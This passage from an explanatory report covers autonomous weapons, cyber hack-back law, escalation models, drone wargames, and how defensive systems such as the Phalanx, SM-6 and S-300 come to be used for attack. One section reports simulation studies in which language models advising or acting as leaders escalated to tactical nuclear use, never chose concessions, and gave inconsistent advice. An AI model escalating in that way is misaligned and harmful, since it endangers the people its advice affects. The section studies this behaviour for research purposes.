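US law broadly follows the same order. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 generally makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without authorization, and it has no exception for victims who hack back. A 2019 House bill would have let companies enter an attacker's computer to identify the culprit or interrupt the attack, provided they notified the FBI first, but Congress did not pass it.

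The government has more freedom. Since 2018 the Pentagon has had a policy of disrupting hostile cyber operations at their source, including on foreign networks. In 2021 the FBI deleted malicious programs from hundreds of private email servers in the United States without first asking the owners. That resembles what Welchia's author tried to do, except that the FBI had a warrant, worked on specific servers it knew attackers had entered, and released nothing that copied itself.

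Japan has gone further in writing such powers into law. Since October 1, 2026, its police and its military, the Self-Defense Forces, may break into servers when they detect signs of a cyberattack and take actions such as deleting harmful programs, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). They can do so before any damage occurs. A senior government figure quoted by TV Asahi, in *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026), compared this to the ability to strike enemy bases, a sensitive idea in a country whose constitution renounces war.

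The law includes some of the safeguards that automatic retaliation would lack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says that officials may act only when necessary to prevent or mitigate serious incidents. An independent committee reviews whether their actions are appropriate and normally has to approve an intrusion in advance, although officials can inform it afterwards if there is no time. Although the program acts on other people's machines, humans decide which servers to enter, so it is not autonomous cyber defense.

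Critics still have reasons to worry. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* raises questions about oversight, civil liberties and international repercussions, since many of the targeted servers will be abroad. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) warns companies that rent out servers that the government may act against malicious systems on their equipment.

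The timing is also awkward. The government's new powers to collect and use communications data, which are one of the main tools the law provides for identifying the right servers, don't take effect until November 23, 2027. Officials can enter servers for more than a year before then, and they are under pressure to do so. After a wave of data breaches, the government announced on November 6 that it would strengthen its ability to get into hackers' servers, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026).

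## Can a fight between machines escalate into a war between people?

No known war has started with automatic weapons firing at each other, so the evidence comes from analogies, wargames and incidents with drones. Machines may escalate a conflict because they react before leaders can intervene, misclassify each other's actions and make force easier to use. They may also calm a crisis, since a lost drone leaves no deaths to avenge and leaders can more easily hold back. Shooting down a missile or a single drone seems unlikely to start a war. The danger grows when automatic systems can strike back, or when machine losses mount until one side attacks a target with people in it.

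### Twenty responses in 200 seconds

Suppose two automatic systems exchange fire, and each responds to the other's last act with one r times as large. If the first act has size 1, the nth response has size rⁿ. At r = 1.2 and ten seconds a round, the twentieth response comes after 200 seconds and is about 38 times as large as the first act. At r = 0.8, the twentieth response is only about 1% as large as the first act, and the exchange has effectively ended.

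Speed doesn't determine whether the exchange grows, but it can leave leaders no time to lower r. With one round a day, r = 1.2 would still produce a 38-fold response on day 20, but leaders would have had almost three weeks to call each other or order smaller responses. After 200 seconds, they may not know that anything has happened.

r can exceed 1 even if neither side wants to escalate. If each side tries to match the other's last act but overestimates it by 20%, r is 1.2. Restraint by one side can be enough to stop escalation. If one side responds with 1.5 times the violence it received and the other with 0.6 times, each pair of responses multiplies the violence by 0.9, and the fight slowly dies down. But the restrained side suffers more damage than it inflicts, so its leaders may not stay restrained.

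The model leaves out a lot, including limited ammunition, allies who join in, and either side's ability to stop. It also measures wrecked drones and dead sailors on a single scale, although leaders may answer the first with less force and the second with more. In that case, r would jump as soon as somebody died.

The most important omission for machine-target exceptions is that some responses give the other side nothing to respond to. A Phalanx gun shoots down an incoming missile but doesn't fire at the ship that launched it. A system that can only intercept can't keep an exchange going by itself, however fast it is. This changes if the system may also fire at launchers, or if it shoots down a surveillance drone whose owner thinks the drone had a right to be there. A rival may also see an effective defense as preparation for an attack, but people decide how to respond to that, and they usually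 have more than ten seconds.

### The "flash crash" and the "flash war"

The usual example of automated systems driving each other out of control is the US stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which draws a parallel with military AI, puts the losses at about $1 trillion.

US regulators traced the crash partly to a program that was selling futures contracts for a large fund. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the market's recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Prices in that market began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

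Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons, has warned that military systems could interact in the same way and cause a "flash war". In a 2018 article excerpted by CNAS (2018), he notes that regulators can halt trading in a stock if its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such fail-safe. He returned to the idea in a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, asking whether humans would struggle to control such fast interactions.

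A flash war is more worrying than a flash crash because nobody can stop two armies at once the way an exchange can stop all trading. Nobody can undo the sinking of a ship either, whereas exchanges canceled thousands of the most absurd trades from that afternoon.

Other differences make a flash war less likely. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and a ship carries a limited number of missiles. The analogy fits cyberattacks better because software doesn't have these physical limits, although a victim may not know whom to strike back at. The trading programs were also allowed to both buy and sell, whereas most automatic defenses in service are allowed only to shoot at what is coming toward them, not to counterattack.

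CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* gives another reason for skepticism. It accepts that flash wars are possible but argues that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. That is probably true, but a flash war wouldn't require a leader to do so. One could start if several commanders left their systems in automatic mode without knowing how the systems would interact. Even a single system can be hard to predict, as in 2003, when a Patriot officer didn't anticipate what one battery would do.

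Scharre considers a ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but circuit breakers vital, according to a summary of the interview by Rodriguez. One circuit breaker would be a limit that each side builds into its own systems before any fight. After three retaliatory strikes, or 30 seconds, the software would launch no more until a commander approved. At r = 1.2, the third response is only 1.7 times as large as the first act. The limit shouldn't apply to interceptors, because the enemy's missiles won't stop while a commander decides.

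A country can adopt such a limit alone, but an enemy who learns of it may time an attack to exploit the pause. An agreement between rivals would be better. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) proposes that the United States and China extend their existing safety agreements to uncrewed systems, consider keeping armed systems out of certain areas, and create a way to signal that a system is out of control. Some current rules for encounters at sea and in the air cover only crewed craft, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

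CNAS acknowledges that such agreements can be weak. States break them when they become inconvenient, and China has often rejected US efforts to restore military communication links. Chinese and Indian troops killed each other on their disputed border in 2020 despite several agreements. But CNAS thinks those agreements may have saved lives, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.

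### "We are not going to war over a Predator"

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) is the best experiment on how people react to losing a drone. It randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as a US military planning cell in a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and its neighbor Dakastan, which was a US ally. Katunia had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the team had 30 minutes to plan a response. For four teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was a plane with a crew of four, all of whom died.

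None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three of the other teams did. Two of those three also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever the type of aircraft, the chance that those three would be exactly the ones without drones was 1 in 35.

The discussions suggest why the teams differed. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario. On average, they favored milder retaliation for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

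This is good evidence that people respond less forcefully to losing a machine, at least the first time. It is weaker evidence about escalation, because Katunia never answered the teams' plans. The games also involved a cheap, aging drone and only US participants. Since people made every decision, the results don't show how an automatic system would respond.

The drone teams still cared about losing a drone. One planned to escort future flights with fighter jets and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. The escorts would have put pilots within range of the missiles that had just destroyed the drone. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones, especially if it has few.

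Real incidents broadly fit the pattern. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But losing a crew doesn't make war inevitable. When North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, the United States mobilized a large force but didn't strike.

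### Ten minutes from a strike on Iran

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The two governments disagreed about whether the drone had entered Iranian airspace. An Iranian commander said that a US patrol plane with 35 people aboard had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it.

President Trump prepared to strike three sites in Iran and then changed his mind. He wrote the next day that he had asked how many people would die, and a general had told him 150. He said he stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due because it was not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Lin-Greenberg quotes Trump as saying "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a "big, big difference".

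The World (2022) concludes that the incident didn't lead to a broader war, because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's explanation supports this, although he had other reasons to avoid a war with Iran. But the loss of the drone still brought the United States within minutes of an attack that officials expected to kill 150 people. The attack was called off because a person had time to ask about casualties and the authority to stop it. A system programmed to hit back at the missile battery would have had neither the time nor the authority.

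Drone losses are also easier to deny, because there is no pilot for the other side to capture. In July 2019, Trump announced that a US warship had destroyed an Iranian drone in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said it hadn't lost one, so it had nothing to avenge.

### Fewer deaths per clash, more clashes

The same features that make drone losses tolerable also make it easier for states to use force. A Predator cost just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for a similarly capable crewed plane, and sending it put no crew at risk of death or capture. According to Lin-Greenberg's abstract for an earlier version of the paper, drones make states use force more often but help limit escalation once a crisis has begun.

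Defenders have the same incentive. Leaders who expect little retaliation for destroying a drone may be quicker to shoot at one, and Lin-Greenberg reports evidence of this from another wargame. Exceptions for machine targets could strengthen this effect by making it easier to fire on an aircraft because it is uncrewed, even though its owner may see an attack on an expensive and important asset.

Whether drones make war more or less likely depends on how much more common they make armed clashes and how much less likely each clash is to lead to war. Suppose clashes become five times as common, but each is only a third as likely to lead to war. The total risk then rises by about two-thirds. If each clash is a tenth as likely to do so, the total risk falls by half. Nobody has reliable estimates of these numbers.

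The record so far is fairly encouraging. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says that "in many cases" drones haven't led to the wider conflict many people expected. The article adds that drones have made military action more pervasive. So there may be more violence even if the number of wars doesn't rise, and the people living under the drones bear much of it.

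Defenses that work can also buy leaders time. In April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its allies shot down nearly all of them. Israel's response was small, partly because the United States urged restraint, but restraint would have been much harder if the missiles had killed hundreds of people. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that autonomous systems might help countries buy time, but that by speeding up battles they might also make a losing side fear a quick defeat and tempt it to use nuclear weapons sooner.

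### How uncrewed losses led to a sunken submarine

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies in East Asia, with autonomous systems on both sides. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article recounts the moves.

Early in the game, Japan and the United States held a large exercise near disputed islands and set their ships' missile defenses to fully autonomous. China watched but did not respond. This was the closest the game came to a typical exception for systems that only target machines.

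The trouble started when China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The US players couldn't understand what this was meant to achieve. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent out submarine hunters, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died yet, and China may have thought it was taking little risk.

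In the game, Japan and the United States decided they had put up with enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory. The game ended there, but the US players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

RAND concludes that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces on the battlefield are machines, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. This makes sense, but the game only partly supports it. The Japanese and US side relied more on human decisions, yet it was the first to kill anyone. Its players tolerated several machine losses and then responded on a much larger scale. In the simple model, r stayed low for a while and then jumped.

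RAND also found that the speed of autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, misunderstanding seems to matter more than speed, since most moves left people time to think. RAND expects machines to be particularly poor at recognizing when an opponent is trying to de-escalate, which would be a problem at any speed. All of this comes from one exploratory game, and different players might have ended it differently.

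In 2023, CSIS ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, and randomly split them into two groups. Only one group knew how far a rival nuclear power had adopted AI. Over three rounds, the rival moved from pressure to limited missile strikes and then to a large conventional attack.

The two groups' initial responses showed no statistically significant difference, and more than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. CSIS argues that this contradicts the view of AI as inherently escalatory, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The exercises had 29 players, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also tested how people responded to what they knew about a rival's AI, not what happens when two automatic systems meet. Some players also worried that the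 rival's automated warning system would mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack.

### Asking a language model what to do next

Leaders who do have time to think may ask an AI model for advice, and several studies have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. The results shouldn't count for or against letting an automatic interceptor such as the Phalanx fire by itself, because the studies concern strategic advice, and a Phalanx can't threaten a nuclear strike or offer a concession.

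The best-known early study is Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, a single model ran eight countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback escalated most severely.

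In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Telling it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% over ten runs, and it stopped choosing nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. But if an instruction of fewer than 50 words can reduce escalation this much, a careless or aggressive one might increase it.

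In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises lasting 329 turns in total. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, although they sometimes reduced the violence.

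Time pressure seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two.

Accidents are the part of Payne's simulation most relevant to autonomous weapons. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more severe one and told only that model, so the opponent could not know the action was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and they turned two already extreme choices into all-out nuclear war. A real government would face a similar problem if a rival's automatic system malfunctioned and sank one of its ships. The rival might say it was an accident, but the government would have to decide whether to believe that.

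*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, is more reassuring about how often models choose nuclear options, but it also found that their advice was inconsistent. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, 8% to 23% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, depending on the model. These were single decisions, so they can't be compared directly with Payne's long contests. The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An official who asked only once would often not learn that the same model might have recommended something else if asked again.

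### Russian drones over Poland

Repeated drone incursions into Poland have tested how long restraint lasts. Early on September 10, 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighter pilots shot down several of them. Nobody died, but a house was damaged, probably by a missile from one of the defending jets. Poland asked for formal consultations with its NATO allies, and NATO strengthened its air defenses in the east. Neither side attacked the other's forces.

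People decided when to fire and had time to think about it. That time can be valuable even after people have been killed. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in a Polish village, and some early reports blamed Russia. NATO governments waited for evidence and concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defense missile. If an automatic system had retaliated against Russia, it would probably have attacked the wrong country over an accident.

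The incidents continued in 2026, and Poland gave its forces more freedom to respond. According to Großwald's *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone* (2026), Poland's operational commander authorized F-16 pilots in advance on September 17 to shoot down a fast-moving object if it crossed the border, but it came down 4 km short. Later that month, the Greek defense site Onalert reported that Poland was changing its protocols to let its forces shoot down foreign drones and aircraft on the basis of radar.

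On November 20, two Russian missiles and a suspected drone came down in Poland. The prime minister called this a likely provocation timed to coincide with European military exercises, according to PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026). The Irish Times' *Nato jets scrambled after Russian missiles and drone hit Poland* (2026) reports that NATO scrambled jets. The incident did not lead to open fighting. Three days later, another Russian drone entered Polish airspace, according to ABC News' *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says* (2026). Onalert says Polish forces had permission to shoot it down, but it turned back east.

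By early December, Poland was pressing its NATO allies to work out how to stop Russian missiles and drones before they come down on European soil, according to ABC News' *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones* (2026). If NATO intercepted them over Ukraine, its forces would be operating much closer to Russian ones.

More than a year of incursions has not led to a war, which supports Lin-Greenberg's view of drones. But each round has made Poland more ready to fire, as he would expect after repeated incidents. The radar protocol may be the riskiest step, because it reportedly covers fighters as well as drones. Even without an automatic weapon, a crew could mistake a piloted aircraft for a drone and kill the pilot, and the dispute would no longer be only about machines.

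## How do defensive systems come to be used for attack?

A system that can only intercept gives an enemy little to retaliate against, but few interceptors are that limited. An armed force can change an existing weapon's software or target list, or move the weapon forward with advancing troops. It can also widen the permitted targets from munitions to launchers, crewed vehicles and operators, or fire the interceptor at something its designers never considered. All four have happened, at least in part. A person chose the new target in almost every documented case, so the cases are better evidence about how easily weapons change roles than about machines attacking people by themselves.

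### From missiles to boats and ships

In 1999 the US Navy installed the first Block 1B version of the Phalanx, which can fire at small fast boats, helicopters and drones as well as missiles. This required new hardware as well as software. The gun gained a stabilized electro-optical sensor, according to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021). Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* reports that a later "surface mode" in the software improved the gun's performance against targets on or near the water.

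Boats and helicopters, unlike missiles, normally have people in them. In an older fact sheet, the U.S. Navy described the gun as engaging missiles automatically but using a "man-in-the-loop" against boats, helicopters and small aircraft. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) also lists a man in the loop among the gun's features. The Navy added new kinds of targets but apparently didn't extend the automatic mode to them, which is what supporters of exceptions for machine targets would hope for.

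The automatic mode was never only for missiles, though. The 2021 fact sheet includes "high speed aircraft", which usually have pilots. The Navy is also more cautious about boats than Directive 3000.09 requires. Under the directive, a supervised automatic mode for use against attacking speedboats would probably not need senior review.

The Navy went much further with the Standard Missile-6 (SM-6), which it uses to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles. In February 2016, Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced that the SM-6 would also attack ships more than 200 nautical miles (370 km) away, according to USNI News (2016). The Navy had already tried this in January, when an SM-6 struck the decommissioned frigate *Reuben James* off Hawaii (Dillow, 2016, *U.S. Navy Is Turning Anti-Aircraft and Cruise Missiles into Ship Killers*). The frigate was empty, but one like it in service would have a crew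 of about 200. IHS Jane's 360's *SM-6 missile demonstrates anti-surface capability with Aegis Baseline 9* (2016) calls the new mode "offensive".

Much of this conversion was in software. According to Warrior Maven, a single SM-6 can perform all its roles, following a different software path depending on the target. On the final approach, the missile's own seeker can guide it without help from the ship that launched it, according to *SM-6* (2016) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. But people still appear to choose which ship to attack. If so, the SM-6 is semi-autonomous in this role and does not need a machine-target exception.

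The Navy wanted missiles with two uses because a warship has a limited number of launch tubes, which are hard to reload. The older SM-2 already had a mode for attacking ships. When USNI News asked in 2015 whether the SM-6 would get one, a senior defense official replied that "you will never get anyone to confirm that". Given such secrecy, treaty drafters who exempted missile defenses by type could have unknowingly exempted an anti-ship weapon, and an inspector counting launch tubes could not have told what the missiles inside were for.

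### Moving the weapon forward

Ukraine has put counter-drone weapons on ground robots and naval drones. Its 208th Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade says one of its ground robots shot down a jet-powered Shahed on November 23, 2026 (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). Army Recognition describes a Ukrainian naval drone that launched an interceptor at a Russian drone in flight. In both cases the target was still an uncrewed aircraft, and putting the weapons on vehicles mainly let the defenders cover more of the sky.

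A weapon that shoots only at drones and missiles can still support an attack. Suppose an automatic gun is mounted on a tank driving toward enemy trenches. Its target list is the same as at a base, but it now destroys the drones that the soldiers in the trenches need to stop the tank. Russia did something similar on a larger scale. Ukrinform's *Russia increases use of air defence missiles for ground attacks* reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence thinks Russia almost certainly deployed its S-300 and S-400 air defenses near Ukraine from the start of the invasion. The same batteries would protect Russian cities if they were stationed there.

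The directive's local-defense exemption applies even when the defended platform is advancing. This is partly reasonable, because drones threaten the crew of an attacking tank as much as the crew of a parked one. But the staff of a fixed base can learn which aircraft normally pass and where stray bullets will land. The crew of a vehicle that enters a new village every few hours has no chance to learn this, so the gun may become more dangerous to bystanders even though its software hasn't changed. There doesn't seem to be a public case in which an army carried an automatic defensive gun forward and it then fired on people by itself.

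### A satellite and a residential area

On February 20, 2008, the cruiser *Lake Erie* destroyed a failed US spy satellite with an SM-3, an interceptor designed to shoot down ballistic missiles. The government said it was worried that the satellite's tank of hydrazine, a toxic fuel, could survive the fall to Earth and hurt people.

The shot took considerable preparation. Antonelli, in *Satellite Shootdown*, explains that the satellite was higher, faster and much colder than the missiles the Navy had practiced on. The cold was a problem because the interceptor homes in on heat. By default, the ship's software also prevented it from engaging friendly objects. Engineers rewrote hundreds of lines of code, modified the missiles and trained the crews, and the defense secretary approved the launch. Over the following weeks, the Navy returned the ships to their normal configuration and sent the unfired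 missiles back to the factory for "de-modification". The Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense* calls the shootdown a "one-time mission".

Some peace activists suspected that the real purpose of the Navy's satellite shootdown was to show off an anti-satellite weapon. Via Satellite (2008) quotes Dan Smith, a retired colonel at a Quaker lobbying group, who doubted this because earlier tests had hit much smaller targets. But he found it "ironic" that the United States had condemned China for destroying a satellite a year before. Whatever the motive, other governments learned that the Navy's missiles could be converted to destroy satellites. The Navy could reverse the changes to its missiles, but its engineers would still know how to make them again.

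Russia's use of the S-300, an anti-aircraft missile, was cruder. In July 2022, a Ukrainian official said Russia had fired 12 of them at ground targets in the Mykolaiv region, according to The War Zone's *Russia Now Firing S-300 Surface-To-Air Missiles At Land Targets In Ukraine*. The missiles were inaccurate even though Russia had fitted them with satellite navigation. Belarus had already tested the S-300 against ground targets in a 2011 exercise. Britain attributed Russia's use of the tactic to "critical shortages" of missiles designed for ground attack.

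To hit something on the ground, an air defense crew enters its coordinates and the height at which the missile should explode. According to Defense Mirror's *Lacking Aerial Threats Russian Air Defense Systems Shoot at Ground Targets*, radar can guide the missile only to about 30 or 40 km. Russia has fired at targets more than 200 km away, and at that range the missile loses the radar signal and lands somewhere near the aim point. The Jerusalem Post reports that two S-300 missiles and four artillery rockets struck a residential area in an attack on Kostiantynivka that killed six civilians.

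The S-300 was badly suited to attacking ground targets, but Russia used it for that anyway, and the mismatch was a large part of the danger to civilians. Technical obstacles to conversion are usually treated as a safeguard, but in this case they made matters worse. The missile's small warhead limited its military value more than the harm it caused. Britain assessed that it could threaten troops in the open and light buildings but was unlikely to penetrate hardened structures.

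### From the missile to its launcher

Shooting down missiles one at a time leaves the enemy free to launch more, so defenders have a good reason to attack the launcher. The move from defense to attack is visible even among small interceptors. Army Recognition describes the Bullet, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, as meant to target both Shahed drones and air-defense systems, which typically include crewed launchers and radars.

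Moving from intercepting missiles to attacking launchers makes targets harder to identify and escalation more likely. A missile heading for a city is clearly a threat, whereas a launcher parked in a forest may never fire. The launcher is also usually on enemy territory, with soldiers in or near it. Yet an exception for "materiel targets" covers both, so a commander could add launchers to the target list without changing the rule. The US directive prevents this only through its other conditions, because flying off to search for launchers is not local defense.

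### The Harpy needs no conversion

The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles until it detects a hostile radar, is designed for attack. Armed forces use such weapons mainly to clear a path for their own aircraft, which may then bomb people. But the Harpy targets a machine that is military by nature, and it identifies that machine by matching a stored radar signal, which is more distinctive than most images. If the rules depended only on whether a system targets machines and recognizes them well, the Harpy would qualify for the same leniency as the Phalanx.

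Unlike the Phalanx, which waits for an attack, a munition that homes in on radar signals travels to the enemy and can dive even when nobody is in danger. The people who operate a radar often sit in a cabin beside it or in the same vehicle. A sensor that detects only the signal can't tell whether the radar is on a school or in a desert.

Horowitz told Schneider that no human supervises radar-homing missiles after launch, but he still thinks they are much better than the area bombing of the Second World War. That is also a fair point in favor of the Harpy, because the alternative may be a less precise attack. However, a pilot who fires a radar-homing missile typically believes there is a particular radar to attack, while someone who launches a Harpy may know only that enemy radars are likely to be somewhere in the area.

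The directive would sensibly require senior review for a US version of the Harpy, as it does for the tank-hunting munition. The ICRC's proposals would let a state use the Harpy only where no civilians were present.

The Harop, a later munition from the same company, carries a camera, so an operator can watch the video, choose a target and call off the attack. This gives a person more control than the Harpy does, but it also allows attacks on more kinds of targets. In April 2016, Armenia's defense ministry said an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus and killed seven Armenian volunteers. A Harpy would not have homed in on the bus, because a bus doesn't emit a radar signal. In May 2025, Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops launched by India, in attacks that killed a civilian and wounded four soldiers.

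The Harpy's restriction to radars protects some people, but not those next to a radar, and it doesn't make the weapon defensive.

### Have interceptors and turrets attacked people?

There is little evidence that anyone turned purpose-built counter-drone weapons on soldiers or crewed aircraft in 2025 or 2026. The clearest cases of attacks on crewed aircraft involved ordinary attack drones.

On September 29, 2025, a Ukrainian drone destroyed a Russian Mi-8 helicopter in flight. Militarnyi's *Downing of Russian Mi-8 by Predators of the Heights* (2025) identifies the drone as a Shrike 10, a first-person-view (FPV) model that a pilot steers by live video, with an anti-tank warhead. The pilot had studied when and where Russian aircraft operated, and flew patrols to wait for them. When no helicopter came, the pilot looked for vehicles. Israel Hayom (2025) says the drone wasn't one of Ukraine's more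 advanced interceptor models. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $500 FPV drone takes down Russia's $10 million Mi‑8 helicopter* (2025) called such successes "extremely rare", with the previous reported cases dating from August 2024.

The same unit later shot down a Ka-52 attack helicopter with an FPV drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable, and Ukrainian drones then returned to attack the crew, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian FPV drone downed Russian Ka-52 helicopter*. People decided to extend the attack from the helicopter to its crew, which required judging whether a downed pilot is still a lawful target. Supporters of machine-target exceptions want to reserve this kind of judgment for people.

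In a third case, Hromadske's *Ukrainian drone hits Russian Mi-28 attack helicopter over Belgorod Oblast* reports that the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said a brigade had hit a Mi-28 in flight over Russia. This doesn't establish that the drone was a converted interceptor. All three cases show drones attacking crewed aircraft, but in the two where the drone is identified, the conversion went the other way, from a weapon for attacking ground vehicles to an anti-aircraft weapon.

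Interceptor crews have mostly stuck to shooting down drones, as intended. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU's Alfa sets record for shooting down enemy aircraft-type UAVs*, one of its units shot down 2,220 drones in 2025, including Shaheds and several reconnaissance models. There also seems to be no well-documented case of an automatic counter-drone turret firing at infantry. This is only weak reassurance, because armies choose which videos to publish and a soldier who fired a turret at a trench might not report it as unusual. Most such turrets carry machine guns, which can kill people without modification.

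### What makes conversion difficult?

Small interceptors have limits. Butterworth-Hayes lists one Ukrainian model, the Zerov-8, with a combat radius of up to 20 km and a warhead of up to half a kilogram. Its detection module is designed for Shahed-type targets, so it would probably be useless for finding soldiers. Another, the Sokyra, is a prototype with a range of 45 km, a flight time of up to 30 minutes and a 750-gram warhead.

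A half-kilogram warhead can't do much to a tank, but it can easily kill someone in the open, since a hand grenade typically weighs about 400 grams. As with the S-300, the warhead's small size limits damage to armored vehicles and solid buildings much more than it limits harm to people. The limited software is a better safeguard, but only while the interceptor flies automatically, because a pilot with a video link can still steer it at a person.

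Armies may refrain from using defensive weapons for attack mainly because they have better tools. An ordinary attack drone carries a heavier warhead than many interceptors and costs less, so a commander has little reason to use an interceptor against a trench. Russia turned to the S-300 when it ran short of missiles designed for ground attack, and the US Navy gave the SM-6 an attack role because launch tubes were scarce. On this view, conversion is most likely when the right weapon is missing and the defensive one is plentiful. Ukraine's factories can already produce more interceptors than its forces need, so interceptors might soon be plentiful there.

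Legal procedure can slow conversion too, since US commanders need senior approval to take a weapon outside its exemption. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) explains that the Pentagon must now also report waivers of the directive to Congress. The satellite shot was approved at the highest level even though nobody was aboard the target. But officials had weeks to prepare, and a local commander who can change a target list in a menu may not think of that as a modification.

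### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States. The plan, now called Golden Dome, would connect existing systems such as Patriot and Aegis with new sensors, new interceptors and possibly weapons in orbit. It is probably the most ambitious system for targeting machines that anyone has proposed.

The Pentagon wants an initial version of Golden Dome by the summer of 2028 and the complete system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Congress gave the program nearly $25 billion in 2025, but in November 2026 its funding for the next year was still uncertain. The program's director, General Michael Guetlein, puts the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years, although The War Zone (2026) notes that the office complained about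 how little of the design the Pentagon had disclosed.

Guetlein wants to let operators choose how much of the process is automatic, "from none to fully automated" (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, 2026). Software would combine data from many kinds of sensors, match an interceptor to each threat, and check whether the threat was destroyed. He expects operators to use more automation as a fight speeds up. Patriot crews had a similar choice in 2003, and one officer gave a fatal order without realizing which mode the system was in. A setting with several levels would give operators more chances to make that mistake.

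DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large Golden Dome tests, in 2026, concentrated on this software and on the links between sensors and weapons. The Pentagon's independent test office did not oversee the main test in June. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a separate body leads the validation and works closely with that office. This arrangement may be adequate, but outsiders can't easily check.

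A provision in the annual defense bill passed in 2025 reserves decisions to engage missiles for federal employees and the armed forces. Toh interprets it as a response to companies that wanted to sell missile defense as a subscription. The provision clearly stops a contractor from deciding when to fire, but it is less clear whether an officer who selects full automation has made the decision the law requires. The shield also does not fit easily into the directive's exemption for local defense, since it would permanently cover much of a continent.

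### Interceptors in orbit

The most contested part of the plan is a layer of space-based interceptors. Some of them would hit missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the engines are still burning. A missile is easy to see then and hasn't released decoys, but the interceptor has to be close by.

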